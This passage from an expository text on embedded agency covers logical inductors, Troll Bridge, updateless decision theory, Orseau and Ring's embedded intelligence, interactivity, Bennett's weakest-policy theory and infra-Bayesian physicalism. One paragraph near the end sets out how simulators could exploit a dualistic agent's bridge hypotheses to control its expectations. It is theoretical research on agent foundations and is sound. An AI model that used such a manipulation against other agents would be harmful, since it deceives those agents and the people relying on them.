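P is a probability and E is an expected value. In the first line, "clearly" means by more than a small margin that can shrink over time. The inductor can therefore be wrong about its own probability when that probability is almost exactly a or b, as it is for the paradoxical sentences.

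The second line means that a logical inductor doesn't expect its opinion to move in a particular direction. If it knew it would believe a sentence tomorrow, it would already believe it today. The third line means that if it supposes it will later be more than 95% sure of a sentence, then under that supposition it is at least about 95% sure of it now, however unlikely the sentence seems otherwise.

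A logical inductor should not trust its later self completely. Suppose φ is true exactly when its later probability is below 50%. If the inductor learns that the later probability is at least 50%, it should conclude that φ is false instead of deferring to its later self. The exact theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1. The inductor gives φ a probability near 0 on the assumption that its later probability for φ is exactly 50%, but about 50% on the assumption that it is extremely close to 50%.

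None of this contradicts Löb's theorem, because the inductor doesn't prove that its beliefs are reliable but learns it from its record, much as it learns to trust PA. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor eventually gives a probability near 1 to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction in at most f(n) symbols. It never becomes certain that there is no such proof of any length, because PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency.

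### What "in the limit" leaves out

These results describe what eventually happens over an infinite sequence of sentences, and they guarantee nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day. A market could price everything at 50 cents for its first billion days and still be a logical inductor, as long as its later prices met the logical induction criterion.

There is also no general way to know how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any margin, a day after which the theorem's price would stay within that margin of $1. One could then determine whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses one of these deadlines. A provable sentence would never miss one, and an unprovable sentence eventually would, because its price settles below $1. No program can determine provability for every sentence, so no program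 can calculate the deadlines.

A logical inductor is computable, so it is much closer to a real machine than AIXI or an agent with a reflective oracle. But the published algorithm is far too slow to run. It tests each possible set of prices against every assignment of true and false to the sentences in the day's trades, and 300 sentences have about 10^90 assignments.

A better algorithm would help, but no logical inductor can be as fast as the traders it has to withstand. If a trader had time to calculate the exact price of the 80-cent sentence, it could determine whether the sentence was true and profit every time. The market therefore has to be harder to compute than any trader, much as AIXI is harder to compute than its environments. Unlike AIXI, a logical inductor can still have accurate beliefs about itself. A trader may detect only that two prices are inconsistent, without reproducing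 the whole market, and the market combines many such findings.

Garrabrant and colleagues say logical inductors are not for practical use. They hope the method will lead to useful approximations, just as Solomonoff induction has practical counterparts in programs that combine many predictors. An approximation could use only very fast traders and look for roughly stable prices, though its guarantees would be weaker.

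### From belief to action

A logical inductor has beliefs about itself but doesn't choose actions. Turning it into an agent requires specifying how it should evaluate actions it won't take.

If the agent is a deterministic program, every action but one is logically impossible. Questions about what would follow from something impossible are called counterpossible, and people often answer them sensibly. In 1993, a mathematician might have said that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, the strictly logical answer is that every statement would follow from its being false, including 1 = 2.

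A logical inductor may give reasonable answers while a question is still open, because its probabilities have to allow for both outcomes. But once the inductor is nearly certain that a sentence is false, nothing guarantees that its probabilities conditional on that sentence will be sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues leave this problem unsolved.

#### Troll Bridge

The "chicken rule" is one way to block the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. If an agent proves that it won't take an action, it immediately takes that action, much as the contrary agent at the fork does the opposite of what is predicted. As long as its logic is consistent, the chicken-rule agent can never prove what it will do, so the spurious proof fails.

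The forum post *Troll Bridge* presents a problem, due mainly to Sam Eisenstat, in which this remedy goes wrong. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a fault in its logic:

| What the agent does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| crosses, and its logic is consistent | 10 |
| crosses, and its logic is inconsistent | −10 |
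| doesn't cross | 0 |

Suppose the agent reasons in PA and takes whichever action it can prove to have the highest payoff. It doesn't cross unless it has a proof that favors crossing. It can then argue as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent crosses only if PA also proves that crossing pays something better.
3. PA has then proved two different payoffs for something that the agent actually does, so PA is inconsistent.
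4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing really does pay −10.
5. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, then crossing pays −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays −10.

The agent stays where it is. This is understandable, because a consistent PA can't prove its own consistency, and the agent acts only on proofs. But the agent is certain the bridge would blow up, which is odd because it seems it should be unsure.

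An agent that weighs probabilities makes a clearer mistake. Suppose it crosses whenever it gives crossing a probability of zero (the chicken rule), and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent thought there was a one-in-a-million chance of this, crossing would have an expected payoff of about 9.99998, and it should cross. But it concludes, by a similar argument from Löb's theorem, that crossing is certain to have a payoff of −10. It would refuse to cross even if the payoff from an explosion were only a millionth of a unit below zero.

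Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem either. In one version, the agent acts on a logical inductor's expectations and sometimes explores at random, and the troll also punishes random crossings. According to the post, this agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it notices the proof and stops. A trial-and-error learner that did no logical reasoning would keep crossing if it began with enough confidence.

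These agents treat crossing as evidence about their own logic, much like the evidential agent that won't pet a kitten.

#### Replies to Troll Bridge

One reader thought the first agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its logic was consistent. The logic could prove its own consistency only if it were inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up. The post's author replied with an example from chess. A player who thinks "I would have to be insane to make that move, so I would play the rest of the game badly" may reject a good move only because they weren't going to make it. The player has to work out a move's consequences before judging whether it is insane. The author also objected that the agent reasons as if crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

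Another objection is that the argument depends on the agent's default action, since an agent that crosses when it finds no proof would reason differently. But one can adapt the troll to that agent, and it would be worrying if good judgment depended on such a detail.

Another approach is to judge a consequence by the length of its proof. If "crossing yields 10" has a much shorter proof than "crossing doesn't yield 10", one could treat the payoff of 10 as the real consequence. Scott Garrabrant conjectured a rule of this kind, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against it with an early version of the same problem, in which one action yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the other always yields 5.

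An agent could also treat its choice as an intervention, as causal decision theory does. It would hold the consistency of PA fixed while it compared crossing with staying, and it would cross. This seems right here, because crossing can't change whether PA is consistent. But the agent would need a rule for which mathematical facts to hold fixed. If it also held its own program's output fixed, it couldn't consider any alternative to its actual choice. If it let only its own output vary, it would again consider impossible outcomes in which two copies of the same program choose differently.

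Agents that use the chicken rule fail at Troll Bridge, but dropping the rule exposes them to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common. The post's author concedes that Troll Bridge may be too hard to solve and that such situations are not a pressing danger. Troll Bridge is useful as a test for theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

#### Deciding before the facts are in

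Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids some problems with self-prediction by choosing whole policies. The agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice gets a high or a low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at predicting how Alice reasons:

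| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| show low cards | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

If Alice has a low card and considers only her present situation, she shows it and loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high. Before the game, she would prefer to commit to never showing a card, and under updateless decision theory she keeps to that policy even when her card is low.

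The theory works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, as an ideal Bayesian can. A bounded agent keeps thinking of new possibilities and proving new theorems, so its earlier self may never have considered the question, or may have had poor beliefs about the mathematics involved. An agent that always defers to that self ignores what it has since learned by thinking, but one that doesn't loses the benefits of commitment. How to combine updateless decisions with logical uncertainty remains an open problem.

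#### Thinking with a scratchpad

A bounded agent also has to decide what to think about. Nobody can make a logical inductor concentrate on one conjecture, because the algorithm has no way to direct its own computation. Abram Demski's scratchpad problem extends this difficulty to computation outside the agent.

Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper writes down partial results, reads them and continues. In the interaction loop, writing is an action and reading produces a percept. But the paper serves as memory, and the person learns an arithmetic fact that already followed from what they knew. A model with a fixed boundary between agent and environment must describe the same calculation differently depending on whether the person does it in their head or on paper.

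Logical induction can handle part of this. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a market can price statements about a webcam image as well as sentences of mathematics. If the camera pointed at a calculator, the market could learn that the display matches certain facts of arithmetic, and adjust its prices before its own theorem prover had proved those facts. But the market can't operate the calculator. An agent able to do so would have to estimate how useful a calculation would be before knowing the result, and decide whether to do it internally or on the calculator. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program might direct the computing, using a partly trained logical inductor to predict which facts are likely to be relevant, but they describe this as speculation.

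## Agents computed by the world they act in

When someone multiplies two numbers on paper, part of the calculation takes place outside their head. Some theories drop the distinction between inside and outside. They describe the whole world as one computation and the agent as a finite part of it, so an anvil falling on the agent is also a step in that computation.

### From shared memory to shared computation

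Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, move the agent into its environment in two steps.

The first step is to put the agent's code and memory inside the environment. At each time step, the agent's current program outputs a candidate for its next program, and the environment determines which program the agent gets. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and percepts, because the environment can read and overwrite anything in the agent's memory. However, an outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the program.

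This step rules out any guarantee that a reward-seeking agent will do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any such agent, there is an environment that checks for its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

In the second step, the environment also runs the program. If the agent thinks slowly, the world changes in the meantime. The environment determines how much computing the agent can do, so the theory no longer needs a separate time limit. The agent may also improve or damage the hardware it runs on. The only limit left is l, the maximum length of the starting program in bits. For a real project, this is the amount of code the programmers are willing to write.

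Orseau and Ring then define the most intelligent agent as the best starting program:

```
best program     =  the π_1 of at most l bits with the highest V(π_1)

V(π_1...π_t-1)   =  sum over π_t of  ρ(π_t | π_1...π_t-1) × [γ_t × u(π_1...π_t) + V(π_1...π_t)]
```

Here π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at step t, and ρ is the probability that the environment produces that content next. The utility u is between 0 and 1, and the weights γ_t add up to 1. AIXI's planning formula maximizes over actions at every step, but this one maximizes only over the starting program and predicts everything after that.

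One example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 as long as the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

Suppose the designers count 100 steps equally. They think that gliders will come from the left with probability 0.7 and from the right with probability 0.3, and that an unprotected heart will last 20 steps. A third design detects gliders and dodges them, but survives only 90 steps:

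```
wall on the left:     0.7 × 1.0  +  0.3 × 0.2  =  0.76
wall on the right:    0.7 × 0.2  +  0.3 × 1.0  =  0.44
glider detector:      0.7 × 0.9  +  0.3 × 0.9  =  0.90
```

The detector wins if it fits within l bits. Otherwise the left wall wins, although it represents nothing at all, including itself.

### A measure for designers

An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so its reasoning has to refer to itself. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by ranking programs from outside the world. The best program deals with self-reference only as far as doing so improves its ranking, and it need not contain the utility function the designers use to judge it.

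Orseau and Ring conclude that only the processes that define the starting program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice, though they are part of the world too. The line between agent and environment may disappear soon after the start, and π_t then only marks the part of the world that the utility function takes as input. Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the computation is the agent and what it would mean for the agent to die.

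MIRI objects that the definition relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside, which no embedded agent can do. Like AIXI, the designer is outside the world it reasons about.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. For example, if ρ destroys every starting program except one meaningless string, that string is the most intelligent agent under the formula.

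Orseau and Ring admit that they know little about ρ. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) notes that ρ must already describe our beliefs about the environment, so the definition does little to explain how an agent could learn what world it is in. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states that the framework gives no way to calculate ρ, because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes.

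These objections are fair if the aim is a theory of learning. The definition still works as a standard for designers, and it includes effects of computation that AIXI's formula leaves out. In the Heating Up game, for example, a program that runs cool would score higher than one that runs hot.

A theory of the agent's own beliefs has to allow for a world that the agent can't compute. AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, can't do this. Soares points out that its hypotheses take at most t steps per turn, but AIXItl itself takes longer, so any world that runs AIXItl must also take more than t steps. AIXItl therefore assigns zero probability to every world that could contain it.

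### A world that is bigger than any agent in it

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues ask what small agents should do in a world that computes them. The big world hypothesis is that an agent may be too small to learn the best fixed way of behaving and should keep adapting instead. Researchers usually model this by manually limiting the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues derive the limit from the fact that the world contains the agent.

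They call the world a universal-local environment. It has unlimited locations, all but finitely many of them blank, and each holds one of finitely many symbols. The environment is universal because it can run any program, and local because the next symbol at each location depends only on a finite neighbourhood, with the same rule applying everywhere. The Game of Life meets both conditions.

An embedded automaton is an agent made of such locations. Some hold its input, some its output and some its internal state. One rule determines the output and another updates the internal state, and the environment carries out both.

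The boundary of a region is the set of outside locations that can affect it within a given number of steps. In the Game of Life, influence spreads by at most one cell per step. For an agent that fills a square of 100 × 100 cells, the boundary grows as follows:

| Steps ahead | Outside cells that can affect the agent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 404 |
| 10 | 4,400 |
| 1,000 | 4,400,000 |

The agent has only 10,000 cells, so it soon can't even store everything that may affect its own future.

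Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partly observable environment if its input covers the whole boundary of its internal state. The usual interaction loop then correctly describes one part of the world as seen from outside. Here, an anvil that hits the agent is an input that changes its internal state. The agent is whatever occupies the internal cells, so whatever the anvil leaves there still counts as the agent.

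The internal state also limits what the agent can do. An agent with three two-valued cells has eight internal states. If its input never changes, it must start repeating itself within eight steps, so it can't produce a signal on every ninth step forever. A real agent also can't sense or change arbitrarily small parts of its world, since its own inputs and outputs have a minimum size, and the world may need many steps to compute one step of the agent.

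### Complex but predictable behaviour

Lewandowski and colleagues propose a goal for such an agent, called interactivity. Let K be algorithmic complexity, or shortest-program length. Behaviour here means the agent's inputs and outputs:

```
interactivity  =  K(future behaviour)  −  K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)
```

Suppose three agents each output 1,000 bits. The first outputs only zeros, so both terms are close to 0. The second copies fresh random bits from its surroundings, so both terms are close to 1,000. Both agents have little interactivity. The third repeats 1,000 random bits that it output earlier and stored. Its future is complex, but almost all of it can be predicted from its past, so its interactivity is nearly 1,000.

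The third agent needs about 1,000 bits of memory. In general, an agent must divide its capacity between producing complex behaviour and making that behaviour predictable from its past. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that an agent's highest possible interactivity lies between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant.

The upper limit is weaker than it seems, because the proof assumes that an agent's behaviour can't be much more complex than the agent, and some of that complexity may come from the agent's surroundings. If the surroundings kept sending the same 1,000 random bits, an agent with almost no memory could copy them and also score nearly 1,000. The constant must cover everything the surroundings contribute, which may be far more than the agent's capacity. The limit is therefore most informative for an agent that produces all of its own experience.

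#### Scoring an agent by its own predictions

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, so the practical version uses the agent's own prediction errors. The agent makes two copies of its predictor, freezes one and lets the other keep learning. The agent's score is the total squared error of the frozen copy minus that of the learning copy.

Take a very simple predictor that expects the agent's last action again. The frozen copy keeps its first guess, while the learning copy updates after every action. If the guess starts at 0 and each round has three actions, the scores are:

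| Actions in rounds 1 and 2 | Round 1 score | Round 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, then 0, 0, 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, then 5, 5, 5 | 75 − 25 = 50 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, then 4, 5, 6 | 14 − 3 = 11 | 14 − 3 = 11 |
| 1, −1, 1, then −1, 1, −1 | 3 − 9 = −6 | 8 − 12 = −4 |

The agent that jumps to 5 scores well once, but then there is nothing left to learn. The alternating agent's behavior is too hard for this predictor to learn. Only the agent that continues to change in a way the predictor can learn keeps scoring. An agent that stops learning scores 0, because its two copies make the same errors.

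#### The experiments

Lewandowski and colleagues tested this goal on agents that observe only their own actions. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers. The policy, a neural network, computes the next action from the last one, and a linear predictor estimates a discounted sum of future actions. At every step, the agent simulates its next 10 actions, adjusts the policy to raise the score, acts, and updates the predictor. The policy thus learns to produce actions that a frozen copy of the agent's self-model predicts poorly but that a copy that keeps learning can still predict.

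They compared two kinds of policy with up to four layers. Networks with ReLU units, the common nonlinear type, could not sustain interactivity, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Linear networks sustained it by producing a slowly changing wave. A linear predictor can follow such a wave over short stretches but has to keep adjusting. Adding layers to the linear networks helped a lot, while widening them helped only slightly.

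This doesn't show that linear networks adapt better in general. Simulating 10 actions with a four-layer network amounts to training a network 40 layers deep, and the researchers say the resulting instability may partly explain why the nonlinear networks failed. The experiments also had no outside world. The agent's own changing parameters were the part it couldn't observe.

The agent's self-model here is a forecast of its actions, and it leaves out the parameters and learning rules that produce them. An outside observer with the full state of the grid could describe the actions, parameters and learning rules. Interactivity as originally defined would also have to be computed by such an observer, because it requires more computation than the agent has.

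### The charge of computational dualism

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that most theories of AI repeat Descartes's mistake. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. In AI theory, software takes the place of the mind, and an interpreter, the machine that runs the software, takes the place of the gland. The argument goes roughly like this:

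1. Software is only a state of hardware, and what it does depends on the hardware that interprets it.
2. Theories such as AIXI's rate the software by itself.
3. Such ratings are therefore subjective, because they change with the interpreter.

The first premise is controversial. *From Maps to Metabolism* describes the opposing view, computational functionalism, in which abstract computational structure determines mental states regardless of the hardware.

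*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) itself rejects this view, arguing that a computational description of a physical system can be useful even if the system does not consist of computation. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) supports it, arguing that a computer's physical form has no influence on its computations.

Both sides are partly right. Two working computers that run the same program on the same input give the same output, whatever they are made of. But the hardware determines how long they take, how hot they get and what happens when an anvil hits them. The first premise is true of a program's effects on the world, but not of the function it computes.

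The third step relies on Leike and Hutter's 2015 result that AIXI is the most intelligent agent by a standard measure only if AIXI and the measure use the same universal computer. This computer is a mathematical device that determines which hypotheses count as simple, not the machine that AIXI runs on. Moving AIXI to a different chip wouldn't change its prior, but a different prior could ruin its choices on any chip. The result shows that AIXI's rating depends on its prior, and Bennett extends it to hardware only by an analogy described in the paper as very informal.

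Ratings of software can also be objective if they specify the machine that runs it. Russell and Subramanian rate programs for a given machine, and Orseau and Ring rate them within a given world. The charge of subjectivity is strongest against theories meant to rank programs without specifying a machine or a world.

### Choosing the weakest policy

Bennett's alternative starts with a body instead of a program. A body can realize a finite set of facts, called its vocabulary. A statement is a set of these facts that can be true together, and a policy is a statement that restricts what the body does. The weakness of a policy is the number of possible statements that include it. Bennett argues that an agent should choose the weakest policy that fits its experience, rather than the shortest, because the weakest rules out the least.

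For example, suppose the vocabulary has five facts, A to E. A can be true together with B but not with C, D or E, while B, C, D and E can all be true together. The policy "A" is part of two statements, {A} and {A, B}. The policy "B and C" is longer but weaker, because it is part of four statements, {B, C}, {B, C, D}, {B, C, E} and {B, C, D, E}.

Bennett proves that this rule is the best one if every task that the vocabulary can express is equally likely. The argument for this assumption is that any other distribution would mean that the environment favors some goals over others. But a uniform distribution is also a prior, and it depends on the vocabulary. For example, the vocabulary could gain two facts, F and G, that are compatible with A and with each other but not with B or C. "A" would then be part of five statements and "B and C" would still be part of four, so the ranking would reverse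 although neither policy had changed.

Bennett can reply that the body determines the vocabulary, but an outsider still has to decide which of the body's many possible facts to count, much as an outsider has to choose a universal computer for AIXI.

In *No Selves, No Consciousness*, Bennett (2026) tests the rule of choosing the weakest policy in small random worlds with 32 to 64 states. The weakest and shortest policies differed in about 31% of tasks. When every extension of a task was equally likely, the weakest policy matched the best choice, as the theorem requires, while the shortest policy reduced the odds of generalizing by a factor of about 8,000 on average. With one family of unequal probabilities, the weakest policy was still the best choice about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the shortest. This is some evidence that the rule can work under other priors, but the tasks were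 built to separate the two rules.

### A hierarchy of selves

The same paper claims that limited resources, together with the preference for weak policies, force an agent to represent itself at increasing levels of abstraction. Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica (2024), in *Why is anything conscious?*, describe three levels:

| Level | What the agent represents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First-order self | whether it caused an event or only observed it | a fly distinguishes its own movement from movement around it |
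| Second-order self | how another agent predicts it | a raven pretends to hide food while another raven watches |
| Third-order self | how another agent expects it to act on such predictions over time | a person makes a commitment that others can rely on |

They also use these levels to explain consciousness, but the claims about self-models don't depend on that.

Their example of a first-order self involves Bob, who has noticed that Alice wears a raincoat exactly when it rains. If Bob wants rain, he might conclude that he should force Alice to put on the coat. To avoid this mistake, he needs to represent who caused the event. If it rains on 30% of days, then:

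```
P(rain | Alice wears the coat by her own choice)     =  1
P(rain | Alice wears the coat because Bob made her)  =  0.3
```

Pearl's method would delete the arrow between the rain and the coat, as if Bob were acting from outside the world. Bennett and colleagues instead add Bob to the graph as another cause. "Bob did it" becomes an ordinary fact in Bob's model, and he can learn it by comparing events he caused with similar events he only observed. The first-order self is the weakest statement that separates these two kinds of event.

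This puts the chooser inside the model, but it doesn't settle the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. A person infected with the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats also pets kittens by choice, so the label "I did it" is correct, but petting the kitten is still evidence of infection.

#### What the proofs require

Bennett proves that each level is necessary for certain behaviour. The theorem for the first level is that an agent that benefits from treating its own effects differently from other effects must have an internal state that records the difference. This is true, but a single bit is enough to record it.

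For the second level, a speaker has to send one bit to a listener who either reads it correctly or reverses it. Without a test message, the speaker succeeds at most half the time. With one test message and a reply, it can always succeed. Bennett thinks this requires a model of how the listener sees the speaker. But a simple device could store the reply and reverse its signal when necessary, without representing the listener's beliefs.

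In the third theorem, a player can give up some of its payoff to remove its own option of cheating, and the other player trusts it only if it does. Bennett holds that this requires a third-order self. But a vending machine is also bound if its maker builds it so that it can't keep the money without delivering, and it has no self-model. The theorems show that the agent needs some information or some commitment, but not that it must store a nested model of itself.

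Two further simulations also compare strategies that Bennett specified in advance, so they don't show that an agent short of resources would develop a self-model. In one, speakers that sent two well-chosen test messages communicated the right symbol 93% of the time, compared with 19% for speakers that sent none. In the other, binding commitments produced trust in 44% of games when the players interacted for one round and 95% when they interacted for five, while non-binding promises produced none.

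#### Whether limited resources create the levels

The argument from limited resources also conflicts with the conditions that Bennett and colleagues set for each self. The agent's vocabulary must be large enough to express that self, and having it must help the agent survive. They expect higher levels of self to appear as capacity grows. In their account, a nematode worm can learn but has no self, and it searches at random when starving, whereas a bee can return to food it found earlier.

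Limited resources can explain why an agent compresses its self-model, since it can't keep a full record of its own state, but not why it would add a second or third level. Whether another level is useful enough to justify the extra capacity depends on the other agents around it. A fly that lives among animals that never try to predict it may need only to tell its own movements from theirs.

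## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and Cartesian frames: two ways to drop the fixed boundary

An agent that is a small part of a larger computation can't hold a complete hypothesis about that computation, so its prior will usually give the true hypothesis zero probability. Vanessa Kosoy helped develop infra-Bayesianism for agents in this position. In 2021 Kosoy and Alexander Appel used it to construct infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of naturalized induction. A physicalist agent describes the world from no particular place in it, then searches the description for itself. Cartesian frames, which Scott Garrabrant introduced in 2020, keep a boundary between agent and environment but let it move.

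### Beliefs that leave some questions open

A Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions that contains every mixture of its members. If the agent has no idea how likely an event is, the set can include distributions that give the event every probability from 0 to 1. This kind of uncertainty is called Knightian uncertainty. The agent evaluates a policy by its lowest expected utility across the distributions in the set.

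Suppose a hypothesis allows any chance of rain between 20% and 60%. Carrying an umbrella is worth 0.5 whatever the weather, and going without one is worth 1 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The worst expected utility of going without is 0.4, so the agent takes the umbrella. A Bayesian who averaged the range to 40% would expect 0.6 from going without and leave the umbrella at home.

Worst-case evaluation guarantees the agent at least the expected utility it calculated, provided the true distribution is in the set. In AXRP's podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy discusses an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even-numbered days follow a rule. If none of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses describes the odd days correctly, the agent may fail to learn the rule for the even days too, because a hypothesis that is wrong about the even days may fit the odd days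 better. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include this rule without specifying the bits on odd days. Kusum's reflective predictor also learns rules that cover only part of the data, but it needs an oracle.

Infra-Bayesian agents are pessimistic only about what their hypotheses leave open. They have a prior over many hypotheses, and one of these may put a low upper bound on the chance of a stroke in the next few seconds.

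### Which programs does the world run?

A dualistic agent needs a bridge hypothesis to get from physics to its percepts, and Kosoy argues that this distorts its judgement. For example, if someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, every pixel turns black. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description, so a program in which a constant of nature changes whenever this happens is only slightly longer than one in which it doesn't. The agent therefore takes seriously the possibility that covering its camera changes the constant, though a physicist would dismiss it. The agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't treat the fact that the theory of evolution explains its existence as evidence for the theory.

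A physicalist hypothesis covers two things together:

- the physical state of the universe, which different hypotheses may describe in different terms, such as tennis balls or quantum fields;
- the output of every program, including outputs that are mathematically wrong but that the agent can't yet rule out.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs, each combining a state of the physical world with an assignment of outputs to programs. The hypothesis can therefore link the two. For example, the number on a computer's screen should match the output of the program the computer is running. Programs that never stop are also assigned an output, which does no harm because no observation could contradict it.

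The bridge transform uses these links to determine which programs a physical world runs. A program is running if the world would be different had the program's output been different. Take a world with one lamp and one program, P, which outputs 0 or 1. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. Here are three hypotheses about the lamp:

| Chance that the lamp is on if P outputs 0 | Chance that it is on if P outputs 1 | Least probability that P is running |
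|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 30% | 90% | 60% |

The third row is a mixture of the other two kinds of world. With probability 60%, the lamp shows P's output. With probability 40%, it ignores P and has a 75% chance of being on. The total probability that the lamp is on is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% if P outputs 0, and 30% + 60% = 90% if P outputs 1.

To make this exact, the bridge transform adds a set of outputs to each possibility. The set {1} means that the physical world depends on P's output being 1, so P is running. The set {0, 1} means that nothing physical depends on which output is right. A set passes the test if it contains the actual output, and if replacing that output with any other in the set gives a case that the original hypothesis allows:

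```
lamp copies P     output 1, lamp on, set {0, 1}   replace 1 with 0: "output 0, lamp on"   fails
                  output 1, lamp on, set {1}      no other output to try                 passes

lamp ignores P    output 1, lamp on, set {0, 1}   replace 1 with 0: "output 0, lamp on"   passes
                  output 1, lamp on, set {1}      no other output to try                 passes
```

(When chance is involved, the same test applies to whole distributions.)

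The theory needs sets of distributions because the test works only if the agent leaves P's output open. If the agent gave each output a probability of exactly 50%, replacing every 0 with a 1 would raise the probability of a 1 to 100%. That contradicts the hypothesis, so P would count as running even in a world its output doesn't affect.

It also means that what counts as running depends partly on what the agent already believes. Kosoy and Appel suggest there may still be an objective fact about what is running, because an agent that has learned a result is part of the physical world and depends on that result. They haven't turned this suggestion into a theorem.

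### An agent that searches for its own program

A physicalist agent knows its own source code, which it can obtain the way a quine does. This program, G, takes a history of actions and observations and outputs the next action.

To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers two things G might do when its latest observation is a red room, such as raising its left hand or raising its right. If the physical world would differ between these two cases, the world runs G on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. An observation is thus an input on which the world runs G, and the agent needs no separate rule for translating physics into percepts.

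An anvil that destroys the agent's only computer also needs no special treatment. After the impact, nothing in the world depends on what G would do next, so the world no longer runs G. The towel isn't a problem either, because a law of nature that mentioned one particular camera would be very complicated to state in physical terms.

The agent doesn't assume that it exists. If a hypothesis describes a world that never runs G, the agent's choices make no difference there, so it can ignore that world when deciding what to do. The number of copies of G doesn't matter. Kosoy points out that it is hard to say what would count as two copies. Two servers in different rooms might seem to count, but it is less clear whether one computer would if it performed every step twice to catch errors, or if it had thicker wires.

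Bridge hypotheses can also make a dualistic agent think it is in a simulation. Suppose beings in another universe simulate the agent and record its percepts in a form that is easy to read from their physics. If this makes the hypothesis that the agent lives in their universe 100 bits shorter than the true one, that hypothesis gets 2^100 times the prior weight, and the simulators can make the agent expect whatever they like. Physicalist agents could still face such attacks, but the simulators would lose this advantage.

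A dualistic agent might be able to learn physicalism, but its physicalist hypothesis would have to include its own source code, and AIXI has no finite source code. Physicalist agents have the opposite bias and start with little belief in dualism. By contrast, Wyeth's two kinds of agent with a reflective oracle differ only by a constant factor.

#### How it chooses

The agent scores each policy by keeping only the possibilities in which G's outputs match it, finding the worst expected utility under each hypothesis, and averaging these values over its hypotheses. It treats its choice as a mathematical fact about G, so everything that depends on G's output changes with the choice, including the behaviour of copies and the forecasts of anyone who runs G to predict the agent.

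The agent is responsible for G's output on a history only if the world also ran G on every earlier part of that history and G chose the actions recorded there. If someone starts a simulation of the agent with false memories, the agent treats what the simulation does as outside its control. Without this rule, the agent couldn't trust its memory and so couldn't learn.

A physicalist agent has no privileged place in the world, but its model still leaves its choice open. The agent needs Knightian uncertainty about its own future actions, or it couldn't compare policies. Levi similarly concluded that deliberating agents shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

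### Why more computation can never be worse

In the test above, the lamp that ignores P passed with the set {1} as well as with {0, 1}. With the original bridge transform, we can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal some small feature that depends on the program. Kosoy's example is that unknown structures beneath the quantum fields might encode suffering people.

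This has a strange effect on an agent that judges by the worst case. Suppose it values one program at +10 if it runs and another at −10, and has no evidence that either is running:

| | Worst case if the agent does nothing | If the agent runs the program |
|---|---|---|
| Program worth +10 | 0, because it isn't running | +10 |
| Program worth −10 | −10, because it is already running | −10 |

The agent has a reason to run the program it likes but no reason to avoid running the one it dislikes. It therefore behaves as if its preferences met the monotonicity condition, which requires that utility never fall when the world runs more programs and the outputs of all programs stay the same.

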